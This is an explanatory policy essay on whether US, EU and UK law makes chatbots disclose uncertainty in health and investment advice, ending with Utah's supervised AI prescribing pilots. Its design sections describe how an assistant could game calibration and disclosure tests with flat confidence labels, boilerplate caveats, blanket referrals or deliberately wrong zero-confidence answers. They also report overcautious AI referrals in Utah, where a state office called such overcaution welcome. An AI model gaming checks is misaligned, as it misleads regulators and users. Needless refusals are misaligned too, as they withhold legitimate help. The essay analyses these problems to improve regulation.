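Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells a chatbot that her chest has felt tight since the morning and asks whether to go to hospital. She also says she wants to retire in five years and asks whether to move half of her $400,000 from an S&P 500 index fund into bonds. The chatbot answers that the tightness is probably a strained muscle and can wait until tomorrow, and that she should move the money. None of the laws that might apply requires a statement of how likely these answers are to be wrong. Some turn out not to apply, and others require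 the provider to tell her something else.

### The health question in the United States

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA holds that software that gives patients recommendations meets this definition, and the exemption that depends on Criterion 4 covers only tools for professionals. A product built to tell people whether their chest pain can wait would therefore be a device.

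The companies behind general-purpose assistants don't market them as medical devices. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, the FDA wrote that foundation models, the general models on which companies build chatbots and other products, are not generally intended for use as devices.

ChatGPT Health is a harder case. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records they upload. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that it is still a medical device. The FDA can infer a maker's intent from a product's design and from what the maker knows about how people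 use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, and Martin and Peile treat the lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis as a deliberate design choice.

The FDA has refused to accept disclaimers before, in a warning letter to Whoop, which sells a fitness wristband that estimates blood pressure. According to Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, the agency found that Whoop's disclaimers did not outweigh its "medical-grade" marketing and a gauge with coloured target zones (*2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*, 2026).

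If knowing how people use a product is enough, Martin and Peile's argument applies too broadly, since Google also knows that people search for their symptoms. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for ordinary ChatGPT, because applying medical knowledge to one person's records is much closer to a doctor's job. But neither the FDA nor any court has drawn the line there.

#### Exemptions and enforcement policy

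The FDA might choose not to treat an assistant as a device even if it could. Congress also excluded software that supports a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease from the definition of a device, as the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains. The exclusion covers advice on sleeping better but not an answer about chest pain.

The agency's mobile app policy comes closer. Under it, the FDA does not enforce device rules against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. The chatbot's answer resembles the output of such software, although the chatbot follows no fixed checklist and tells the woman to wait. The law firm Covington notes that the January 2026 guidance announced nothing new on health chatbots or symptom checkers, and that the FDA planned to revise the app policy in the 2026 fiscal year. Drafts of the earlier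 guidance proposed leaving some patient tools alone, but the final 2022 and 2026 versions dropped this proposal.

#### What the FDA has said about chatbots

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, gave the plainest statement on this question in January 2026. He told Fox Business that "we're not going to outrun that lion", referring to software that simply provides information, "like ChatGPT or Google", according to MeriTalk. He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns. A television remark doesn't bind the FDA, and its leadership has since changed. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Makary resigned in May, that his acting successor resigned effective 4 December, and that Sara Brenner is next in the post.

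In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes to judge each function by how strongly it directs the user and by how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports several points that bear on the woman's question:

- Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks as high-risk, even though it is only information.
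- Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive.
- A function for patients may rank higher than the same function for clinicians, because patients cannot check the output.
- Sending everyone to the emergency department counts as a harm too.

The paper also lists ten things that developers might have to test before sale, including calibration, expression of uncertainty and readiness to defer to a clinician. False confidence on contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. This is the closest any US health regulator has come to setting an expectation about a chatbot's confidence. However, developers would report the test results to the FDA, and a model could pass without showing patients a percentage.

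For now the paper has no legal effect. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* web page states that it is not guidance, changes no policy and does not consider whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. It also leaves open which functions are devices in the first place, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, so a company that supplied only the underlying model would not face the test. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. Patients, clinicians and companies filed hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

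A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none based on generative AI. Innolitics counts one generative device, a service from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two statements may be compatible, because under the FDA's 2024 paper, a device is generative only if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. In UpDoc's product, a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions.

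MedTech Dive also describes commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview. That matches the agency's practice but overstates the law, since the FDA has never said that a chatbot telling a patient what to do about chest pain falls outside the definition of a device.

### State laws on health chatbots

State legislatures have been more active than Congress. Martin and Peile count more than 200 AI statutes across 48 states, mostly on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. These are some of the laws closest to the woman's health question:

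| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, since 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health | A notice that AI generated the message, and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it |
| California AB 489, since 2026 | Companies that develop or deploy AI | No titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is giving the care or advice |
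| Utah SB 226, since 2025 | People in licensed occupations who use generative AI for sensitive exchanges, including personal medical or financial advice | A prominent notice that the client is dealing with AI |
| Illinois HB 1806, since 2025 | Anyone who offers therapy to the public | A licensed professional must provide the therapy, and may use AI only for limited tasks |

If the woman had asked the chatbot on her Californian clinic's website, AB 3030 would have required the clinic to tell her that she was reading AI output and how to reach a member of staff. The contact information is useful because she can ask a person instead of relying on the AI's answer. If she asked ChatGPT or Claude directly, AB 3030 would not apply, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a health care provider. AB 489 would apply, but an assistant complies as long as it doesn't present itself as a doctor, even if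 it tells her with complete confidence that the pain is a strained muscle.

California's laws, like most of the others, are about who or what is speaking. A fixed warning that an answer comes from AI gives chatbot app users no new information.

Enforcement can also cover chatbot marketing. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general announced an investigation into how companies promote chatbots as mental health tools, Law360 reports. The future of the state laws is uncertain because a December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

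### The investment question in the United States

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities. SEC staff explained in 1987 how they interpret each part of this definition, and a chatbot's provider comes close to meeting every part.

The staff treat a recommendation to put certain percentages into particular types of fund as specific investment advice, but not a general suggestion to divide one's money among securities, life insurance and physical assets. "Move half of your index fund into bonds" is probably specific enough to count.

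Compensation means any economic benefit. It need not be a separate fee for the advice, so a monthly subscription that covers everything the assistant does could qualify. The argument is harder to make for free users, although the staff also count payment from someone other than the person advised, such as an advertiser, as compensation.

A person is in the business of giving advice if she presents herself as an adviser, charges separately for advice, or gives specific advice on more than rare and isolated occasions. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users easily meets the third test. Its provider would naturally reply that it sells a general tool, which users happen to use for securities advice.

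#### The exclusion for publishers

The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after his criminal convictions, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered them because their advice was impersonal and not tailored to any client's portfolio.

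A chatbot's explanation of how bonds work is much like a newsletter article. The answer to the woman is different because the software wrote it once, for her, based on her savings, current fund and retirement date. On the reasoning in *Lowe*, the exclusion fits such an answer badly, and even worse if the assistant can draw on her earlier conversations or see her accounts.

A provider could also raise a First Amendment defence. Three justices in *Lowe* thought that the publisher was an investment adviser but that the First Amendment protected his newsletters. Courts have not settled how far free speech protects software-generated advice to one person, so a provider could not be sure this defence would succeed.

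If a court classified the provider as an adviser, the provider would owe its users a fiduciary duty, including full and fair disclosure of material facts. Those facts might well include known weaknesses of the model. The provider would not have to give a probability for each answer, which the SEC does not require even of robo-advisers.

#### The same model at a registered firm

If the woman instead asks a chatbot in her brokerage's app that runs on the same model, most of the legal uncertainty disappears, because the firm's duties still apply when a chatbot gives the advice. A broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in her best interest, which requires a reasonable basis for thinking that the switch suits her age, finances and goals. A registered adviser has a similar duty. Both must supervise the chatbot and keep the required records, and neither can excuse a bad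 recommendation by blaming the model's supplier.

The firm would therefore have to ask about her other savings and her need for income before its chatbot could properly give the same answer. Asking would reduce the uncertainty from missing data, but the firm would still not have to tell her how often the chatbot's recommendations are wrong. Rules on projections would apply only if the answer included a forecast, such as the chance that her money will last.

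### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It will be obvious to someone who opens the ChatGPT app, but perhaps not to someone using a bank's chat window labelled "Anna". The duty covers only the identity of the system, so a notice reading "You are chatting with an AI" would satisfy it however often the AI gave wrong answers.

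Companies that supply general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that most large developers follow concentrates on dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. A developer could comply with all of this without measuring calibration on health or financial questions, and users don't receive the documentation about limitations.

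The Act's high-risk duties, which include telling the business that uses a system how accurate it is, currently cover neither answer. Investment advice is not on the list of high-risk uses. A health chatbot would generally be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device, and on that question the EU gives a provider's disclaimer more weight than the United States does. EU device law defines a product's purpose by what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis would therefore carry considerable weight, provided the rest of its marketing is consistent with it.

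For the investment question, EU law requires a licence to give personal recommendations on transactions in financial instruments as a regular business. The answer the woman received looks like a personal recommendation, for much the same reasons as in the United States. In 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority warned retail investors about relying on public AI tools, which it does not supervise as investment firms. The warning is on the regulator's website, so she would have to look for it there.

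### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general counterpart to the AI Act's chatbot duty. Its medicines regulator wrote in 2023 that general-purpose language models are unlikely to be medical devices if the developer does not claim they can serve a medical purpose, but that models a company develops or adapts for a medical purpose are likely to be devices. As in the EU, the developer's description matters most.

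Advising on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment is a regulated activity, but generic advice is not. A chatbot that tells a user that people near retirement often hold more bonds is giving generic advice. Telling the user to sell half of a named fund is much more likely to count as regulated advice. If the provider is not authorised, the user normally can't take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service when the advice turns out badly.

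The FCA created a middle category called targeted support, which began in April 2026, to address the shortage of affordable advice. An authorised firm may suggest a product or course of action designed for a group of people with common characteristics, such as those within five years of retirement who hold only shares. The firm does not assess each person's full circumstances and must make clear that the suggestion is not individual advice.

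Of the rules traced here, this one comes closest to an uncertainty disclosure about an answer, because the firm must tell the customer that it has not considered everything relevant to her. The disclosure does not cover how often the suggestion turns out well for people in her group. The rule applies only to firms with the FCA's permission, so the company behind a general-purpose assistant would need authorisation to offer targeted support.

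The FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty. Under the Duty, a bank can decide whether its chatbot mentions the model's confidence. The Duty does not cover an unauthorised provider, even if its chatbot gives the same answer as the bank's.

### What providers tell users without being made to

Providers mostly put their warnings in the terms of service. Under OpenAI's terms, users should not rely on the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The company's usage policy in effect since October 2025 also prohibits tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. This wording puts the responsibility on the user. ChatGPT still generally answers questions about chest pain, and ChatGPT Health is designed to discuss a person's own test results.

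Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, sets conditions for businesses that use Claude to give consumers medical or investment advice. A qualified professional must review the output before it reaches the consumer, and the business must disclose that AI helped to produce it. These conditions don't apply when someone asks Claude the same question directly.

Companies have kept adding medical and financial features. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT's AI Health-Care Push Has a Fatal Flaw*, reports that Anthropic announced a version of Claude that helps clinicians diagnose patients and write notes. Anthropic has also sold a product for financial analysts since 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers the public a finance section with share prices and company accounts. These features give an assistant better data, which can reduce errors but doesn't show the user how reliable a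 particular answer is.

Some developers measure how their models handle uncertainty. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Responding under uncertainty is one of its seven themes. The results describe a model's average behaviour and appear in research papers rather than alongside each answer.

#### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

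In 2025, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou measured how often models warn users unprompted. They put 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photos of skin) to successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it acknowledged that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, so suggesting a visit to the doctor was not enough.

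| | Earliest models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to health questions with a disclaimer | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Answers about medical images with a disclaimer | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

The count covers only the text of the answers, so it excludes the fixed line that ChatGPT and Gemini display under every conversation. It also excludes hedges such as "this is probably a strained muscle", which give the user more information than a disclaimer does. The fall from 26% to 1% therefore doesn't show that users now get less information about uncertainty. Disclaimers are fixed warnings, and the experiments with such warnings give little reason to think that restoring disclaimers would improve decisions much.

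More worryingly, disclaimers were more common on questions about mental health and rarest on those about drug interactions, laboratory results and emergencies, such as the woman's tight chest. A wrong answer to these questions can do harm within hours.

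## What an uncertainty requirement for general-purpose assistants could demand

A legislature that wanted a chatbot to tell the 58-year-old woman how far to trust its answers could require:

1. a fixed warning with every answer
2. a statement of what the assistant doesn't know about her
3. a confidence figure from a model that has passed a calibration test on health and finance questions
4. a referral to a doctor or adviser when confidence is low
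5. proof that people decide better with the assistant's disclosures than without them

| Requirement | What she would see | How a regulator would check it | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Look at the screen | Clutter, which most people soon ignore |
| Missing facts | "I don't know whether you have a pension" | Run scripted conversations that leave out an important fact | Longer answers and more questions |
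| Tested confidence | "85% confident" | Compare the model's confidence with its results on questions with known answers | A high figure may persuade people not to check |
| Referral | "Call an ambulance now" | Run scripted cases for which doctors have agreed the right response | Unnecessary appointments and emergency visits |
| Better decisions | Whichever wording did best in tests | Examine the firm's experiments or repeat them | Slower improvements, and taking part in experiments |

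### Fixed warnings and missing facts

Legislators in New York introduced a bill in 2025 that would require generative AI systems to display a notice that their output may be inaccurate. ChatGPT and Gemini already show one, so the rule would change little, and a provider could weaken the notice further by putting it in small print. Zhou and colleagues found that fuller warnings lowered trust without making people surer when to use a chatbot. They cite an analysis of 127 papers on frightening public messages, which found that such messages worked better when they also told people what to do. A useful warning would therefore probably have to name an action, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain, so it would have to vary with the answer.

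If an assistant had to state which facts it was missing, the statement would differ for each user. Before advising a woman to move half of her savings, for example, the assistant would have to tell her that it doesn't know whether she has a pension. A sensible rule would let the assistant ask instead, because answering a question is often easier than reading a caveat.

An assistant could easily game a rule that requires it to disclose missing facts by ending every answer with "I don't know your full medical history or finances." A regulator could catch this by testing pairs of conversations that differ in one detail, such as whether the user mentions a pension that covers their living costs. A caveat that appears in both versions would earn no credit.

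Assistants may not be able to say reliably when they have too little information to answer. In an exam-based test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-5 usually picked a wrong option even when it could have chosen one saying that the information was insufficient.

### The assistant that is always 80% sure

Suppose a regulator gives each assistant 1,000 questions, half on health and half on money, and passes any assistant with a calibration error below 0.05. A provider finds that its assistant gets 90% of the health questions and 70% of the money questions right, or 80% overall, and programs it to print "80% confident" under every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, where both the average confidence and the share of right answers are 80%, so the calibration error is zero and the assistant passes. The woman sees the same 80% beside the answers about her chest and her bonds, so she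 can't use it to judge which is more likely to be right.

The regulator could test each subject separately. The assistant would then be 10 points off in both health and money, and would fail until the provider changed the label to 90% for health and 70% for money. Splitting health into emergencies, drugs and so on would force the provider to make further distinctions, but every split requires more questions. With 100 questions in a category, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 1,600 questions. Twenty categories would need 32,000 questions at that precision, which the regulator would have to keep secret and replace regularly.

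A better solution is to test resolution as well, meaning how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean call a score that can't do this "entirely uninformative". They criticise the usual measure, the AUROC, because it partly reflects how good a model is at the task. They prefer a ratio from psychology that compares how well a model's confidence separates its right and wrong answers with how well it could, given the model's accuracy. GPT-5 and two other models fell short of the perfect ratio of 1 on three simple tasks, by amounts that varied with the task, so a pass on exam questions would not guarantee good confidence figures elsewhere. The ratio also suits only questions with two possible answers. The AUROC may be good enough for a disclosure rule, because the user needs to know which answers to doubt, not whether the model could have done better.

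A pass mark on the Brier score would also catch the 80% assistant, but it would create a worse loophole, because a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Tool B, from the earlier comparison, has a Brier score of 0.126. If it replaced its 40 less confident answers with wrong ones labelled 0%, its score would improve to about 0.03, while its right answers would fall from 80 to 57. The regulator would also need to set a minimum accuracy.

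Certifying an assistant could mislead users even if it passed its tests honestly. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certifying an AI product raised people's trust before they had used it and made them less vigilant, so it may be wiser to publish the test results than to award a badge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration to become a standard part of model evaluation, and the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists it among the tests that developers of medical devices might have to run. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on accuracy standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, but those would not cover an ordinary chatbot.

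### Referring people elsewhere

A duty to refer would attach an action to the confidence figure, and the trigger would have to be the chance of serious harm rather than low confidence. An assistant may be 95% sure the woman has strained a muscle, but a 5% chance of a heart attack is more than enough reason to go to hospital. Models can take the risk of an answer into account in simple tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive. When Servajean and Servajean told three models that a particular answer carried a high risk, all three became more reluctant to give it. But the researchers spelled out the risk, which a patient may not do.

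A provider could comply by referring everyone, which costs it almost nothing. The regulator would therefore have to count unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed a suitable scoring rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75% the loss is 3 points, so a model with probability p of being right can expect

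p − 3(1 − p)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is above 75%. Reckless guessing loses points, and refusing everything earns none.

A company called Doctronic is testing an AI in Utah that renews existing prescriptions, which gives some evidence of how often a cautious AI refers people to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The physicians considered 31% of these referrals, or about 9 in every 100 requests, overly cautious. They also wanted more information before approving 9% of the AI's recommended renewals. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

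The state office that runs Utah's AI prescribing pilot called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the AI to approve more. To guard against this kind of commercial pressure, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer people, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

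Doctronic's AI can transfer a patient to a physician who works for the company, but a general-purpose assistant can usually only tell the user to find a doctor, which may be difficult on a Sunday or without insurance.

### Testing whether people decide better

The UK's Consumer Duty, which the FCA enforces, offers a way to judge disclosures by their results. Under *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, a firm must, where appropriate, test its communications before sending them to retail customers and monitor their effects afterwards. It must investigate and correct any problem it finds, and it may have to change the product when better wording would not be enough. Testing is more appropriate when a message prompts an important decision, reaches many customers, or could do significant harm if misunderstood. Under the guidance, firms should also avoid unnecessary disclaimers.

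The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights the FCA's rule of thumb that firms should test for the Consumer Duty about as thoroughly as they test to increase sales. This would be a demanding standard for technology companies, which constantly run experiments to see which version of a product people use more.

The Duty doesn't bind unauthorised chatbot providers, but a similar rule could. Under such a rule, a provider would give people health and money questions with known answers, show them the assistant's replies with different disclosures, and record what they decided. Some of the replies would have to be wrong. Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 65% to 70% would take about 1,400 people per version if each answered one question. That is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

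Firms already subject to the Duty often do much less. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), which drew on a survey of 38 firms, found that testing was often superficial, done only once or poorly documented. Several firms treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as evidence that customers understood. One of the better firms redrafted its communications until customers in vulnerable circumstances correctly recalled at least 80% of the key points.

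Requiring only that users recall a warning would be a weak standard, because people who understand a warning often fail to apply it. Belton and colleagues found that participants made worse judgments about credit decisions when they felt better informed, and recommend testing people's decisions in context instead of relying on what they report about themselves. A provider could still game such a test by choosing questions that its assistant answers well, or by trying 20 wordings and reporting the one that did best by luck. To prevent this, a regulator could require firms to register their test plans in advance, and could supply some of the questions itself.

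This approach works better for advice about the woman's chest pain than for advice about her bonds. Doctors can agree that she should have gone to hospital, but nobody will know for decades whether moving half of her savings was a good decision.

### Why assistants are harder to test

A sepsis alarm gives one kind of output about one kind of patient, and the hospital usually learns within days whether it was right. A general-purpose assistant answers many kinds of questions for many kinds of people, and its answers usually can't be checked that quickly. Many of the questions have no agreed answer, so a regulator would have to test the assistant on exam questions and hope that the results carry over to the questions people actually ask.

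An assistant's answer may also contain many claims. If an answer about a drug makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% if the errors are independent, and up to 95% if they tend to occur together. A "95% confident" label could therefore be accurate for each claim but much too high for the whole answer. Giving a figure for every claim would avoid this but make the answer tiring to read, and marking individual claims did not make people more accurate in the experiment described earlier.

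Errors can also build up over a conversation. Suppose the assistant is 60% confident early on that the woman will spend $30,000 a year, and 20 messages later it recommends a portfolio that it would be 90% sure about if that estimate were right. If the recommendation is wrong whenever the estimate is, it has a 54% chance of being right. A calibration test made up of single questions would not detect this.

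Deciding when a rule should apply is also difficult. A medical device has a stated purpose, but a user might mention a tight chest to a general-purpose assistant while asking for a gym routine. The provider would need software to recognise health and money questions, and it would miss some. Exempting products that aren't sold for health purposes would exempt most use of chatbots for health advice. Zhou and colleagues cite a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

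They also argue that people who can't check a medical answer mainly need to decide whether to ask a chatbot that kind of question at all. This favours disclosure by task, such as a statement that an assistant explains test results well but often misses drug interactions. A regulator could check such a statement far more easily than an uncertainty figure for each answer.

### The case against mandated disclosure

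The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general argument against mandatory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, firms must present it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it to decide better. They argue that at least one of these steps nearly always fails. Most people don't want to become experts on every choice they face, and each new notice leaves them less attention for the others. Simplifying doesn't solve the problem, because a short explanation of a complicated matter leaves out important details. They think lawmakers keep passing these rules because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. They also think it can take the place of better regulation.

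Much of the evidence on uncertainty disclosures supports critics who doubt that they work. The warnings about past returns had no effect, and only about one reader in ten understood the probabilities in the EU investment document. ONC made a similar argument when it repealed the disclosure rule for health records because clinicians rarely opened the information.

One reply is that poor disclosures fail and well-designed ones do better. In a 2013 CFPB test with 858 consumers, people using the new mortgage forms answered 29% more questions correctly than people using the old ones. The fund warning that pointed investors to low fees also improved their choices. But better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions. After the EU document was redesigned, readers understood the odds better but chose about as well as before.

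Another reply is that disclosures should go to people whose job is to read them. Few patients would study a table of calibration errors by subject, but a hospital choosing software might, as might a journalist or a company building a product on the model. Firms may also improve because others can compare them. Restaurants in Los Angeles began displaying letter grades for hygiene in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found no convincing evidence that the grades reduced illness, so the public health benefit remains doubtful even in this often-cited example.

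The most demanding option is to adopt only disclosures that have passed a test. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the law professor Lauren Willis proposed that firms be required to show, through outside testing, that enough of their customers understand what they are buying. Firms could meet this standard however they liked, including by simplifying the product. This removes the incentive to comply on paper while customers stay confused, but someone has to pay for the tests and set the pass mark.

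Ben-Shahar and Schneider believe people want advice more than data. Their argument is therefore strongest against a fixed warning and weakest against a duty to refer, since a referral such as "go to hospital" is advice.

### Free speech and liability

In the United States, providers would probably challenge any of these rules under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the burden is reasonable. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it ruled against a California law on notices in pregnancy centres, partly because one of the notices concerned abortion, a controversial subject.

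A measured error rate is factual, but an answer to the woman's question isn't an advertisement, and a provider could argue that a rule on the answer's wording dictates what the company publishes. Courts haven't settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide that it is.

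A rule that requires testing and reporting is easier to defend because it treats the assistant as a product, but it is still open to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they define hate speech and misinformation. The objection to that law is weaker for calibration figures, which are much less contentious than those definitions.

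Providers could also object that plaintiffs would use an uncertainty disclosure against them. If an assistant tells the woman it is 60% sure that her pain is harmless and she dies, her family's lawyer can argue that the company knew the answer was doubtful. Consumer advocates worry about the opposite, that a company will point to the 60% and argue that she accepted the risk. A legislature could address both concerns by providing that a disclosure is neither an admission of fault nor a defence. Utah has done part of this by barring companies in its pilots from using their terms to limit their liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

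### Supervision instead of disclosure

That condition appears in *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which Utah's AI policy office signed with Nolla Health. The agreement allows the company's AI to prescribe acne treatments for a year from 5 October 2026. Patients pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and similar topical drugs. It must refuse or refer anyone under 18, pregnant patients and severe cases.

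Physicians check its work less as the pilot goes on. The table combines the state's account with details from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Length | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
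| 3 | Rest of the pilot | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every side effect or referral |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between its AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If a severe adverse event occurs at any point, every prescription goes back to advance review.

The agreement test is fairly strict. An AI that agreed with physicians only 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The safety test is much weaker. If the treatment seriously harmed 1% of patients, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no cases among the first 100. That may be acceptable for acne creams but wouldn't be for heart drugs. Review in the last stage could also miss problems for some time. If Nolla issued 200 prescriptions a month and 2% were wrong, a sample of 20 would have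 only a one in three chance of including an error.

Physicians' agreement with the AI doesn't show that it is accurate either, because a physician who reviews a case after the AI has prescribed may go along with it. As with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of an AI's findings, a rising agreement rate in Utah wouldn't show whether the physicians had good reason to trust the AI or had stopped checking.

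Still, each of these checks can protect the patient even if she doesn't understand a confidence figure. She can message a licensed physician at any time at no extra cost, a physician's name is on the prescription, and the company must insure itself or carry malpractice cover.

The legal basis is less secure. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke pointed out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needed FDA review. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the earlier refill pilot.

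Doctors have been wary of the refill pilot too. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state formed a working group with the board, and it now requires Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, instead of 250 in total, before it loosens review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either.

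#### Supervising a chatbot

Nolla's AI treats one mild condition with a handful of drugs, so two doctors can check everything it does at first. A general-purpose assistant would give too many answers for that. If it answered 10 million health questions a day, reviewing even 10% of them at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours of doctors' time daily. A regulator could instead order a review of 1,000 randomly chosen answers every month for each subject, and make the provider restrict the assistant wherever errors exceeded a limit. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of answers checked, not their share of the total, so each review would take 83 hours and measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 points. Reviewers would need users' permission or anonymised conversations.

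Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed licensing clinical AI against common standards, much as states license doctors. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that after approval, a company may change its tool considerably without facing the same scrutiny again. Providers update general-purpose assistants often, so a licence or an audit could soon be out of date.

Sampling also measures errors only after people have acted on the advice. An audit in January might show that an assistant had too often told people with chest pain to wait, which would be too late to help a woman who asked in December.
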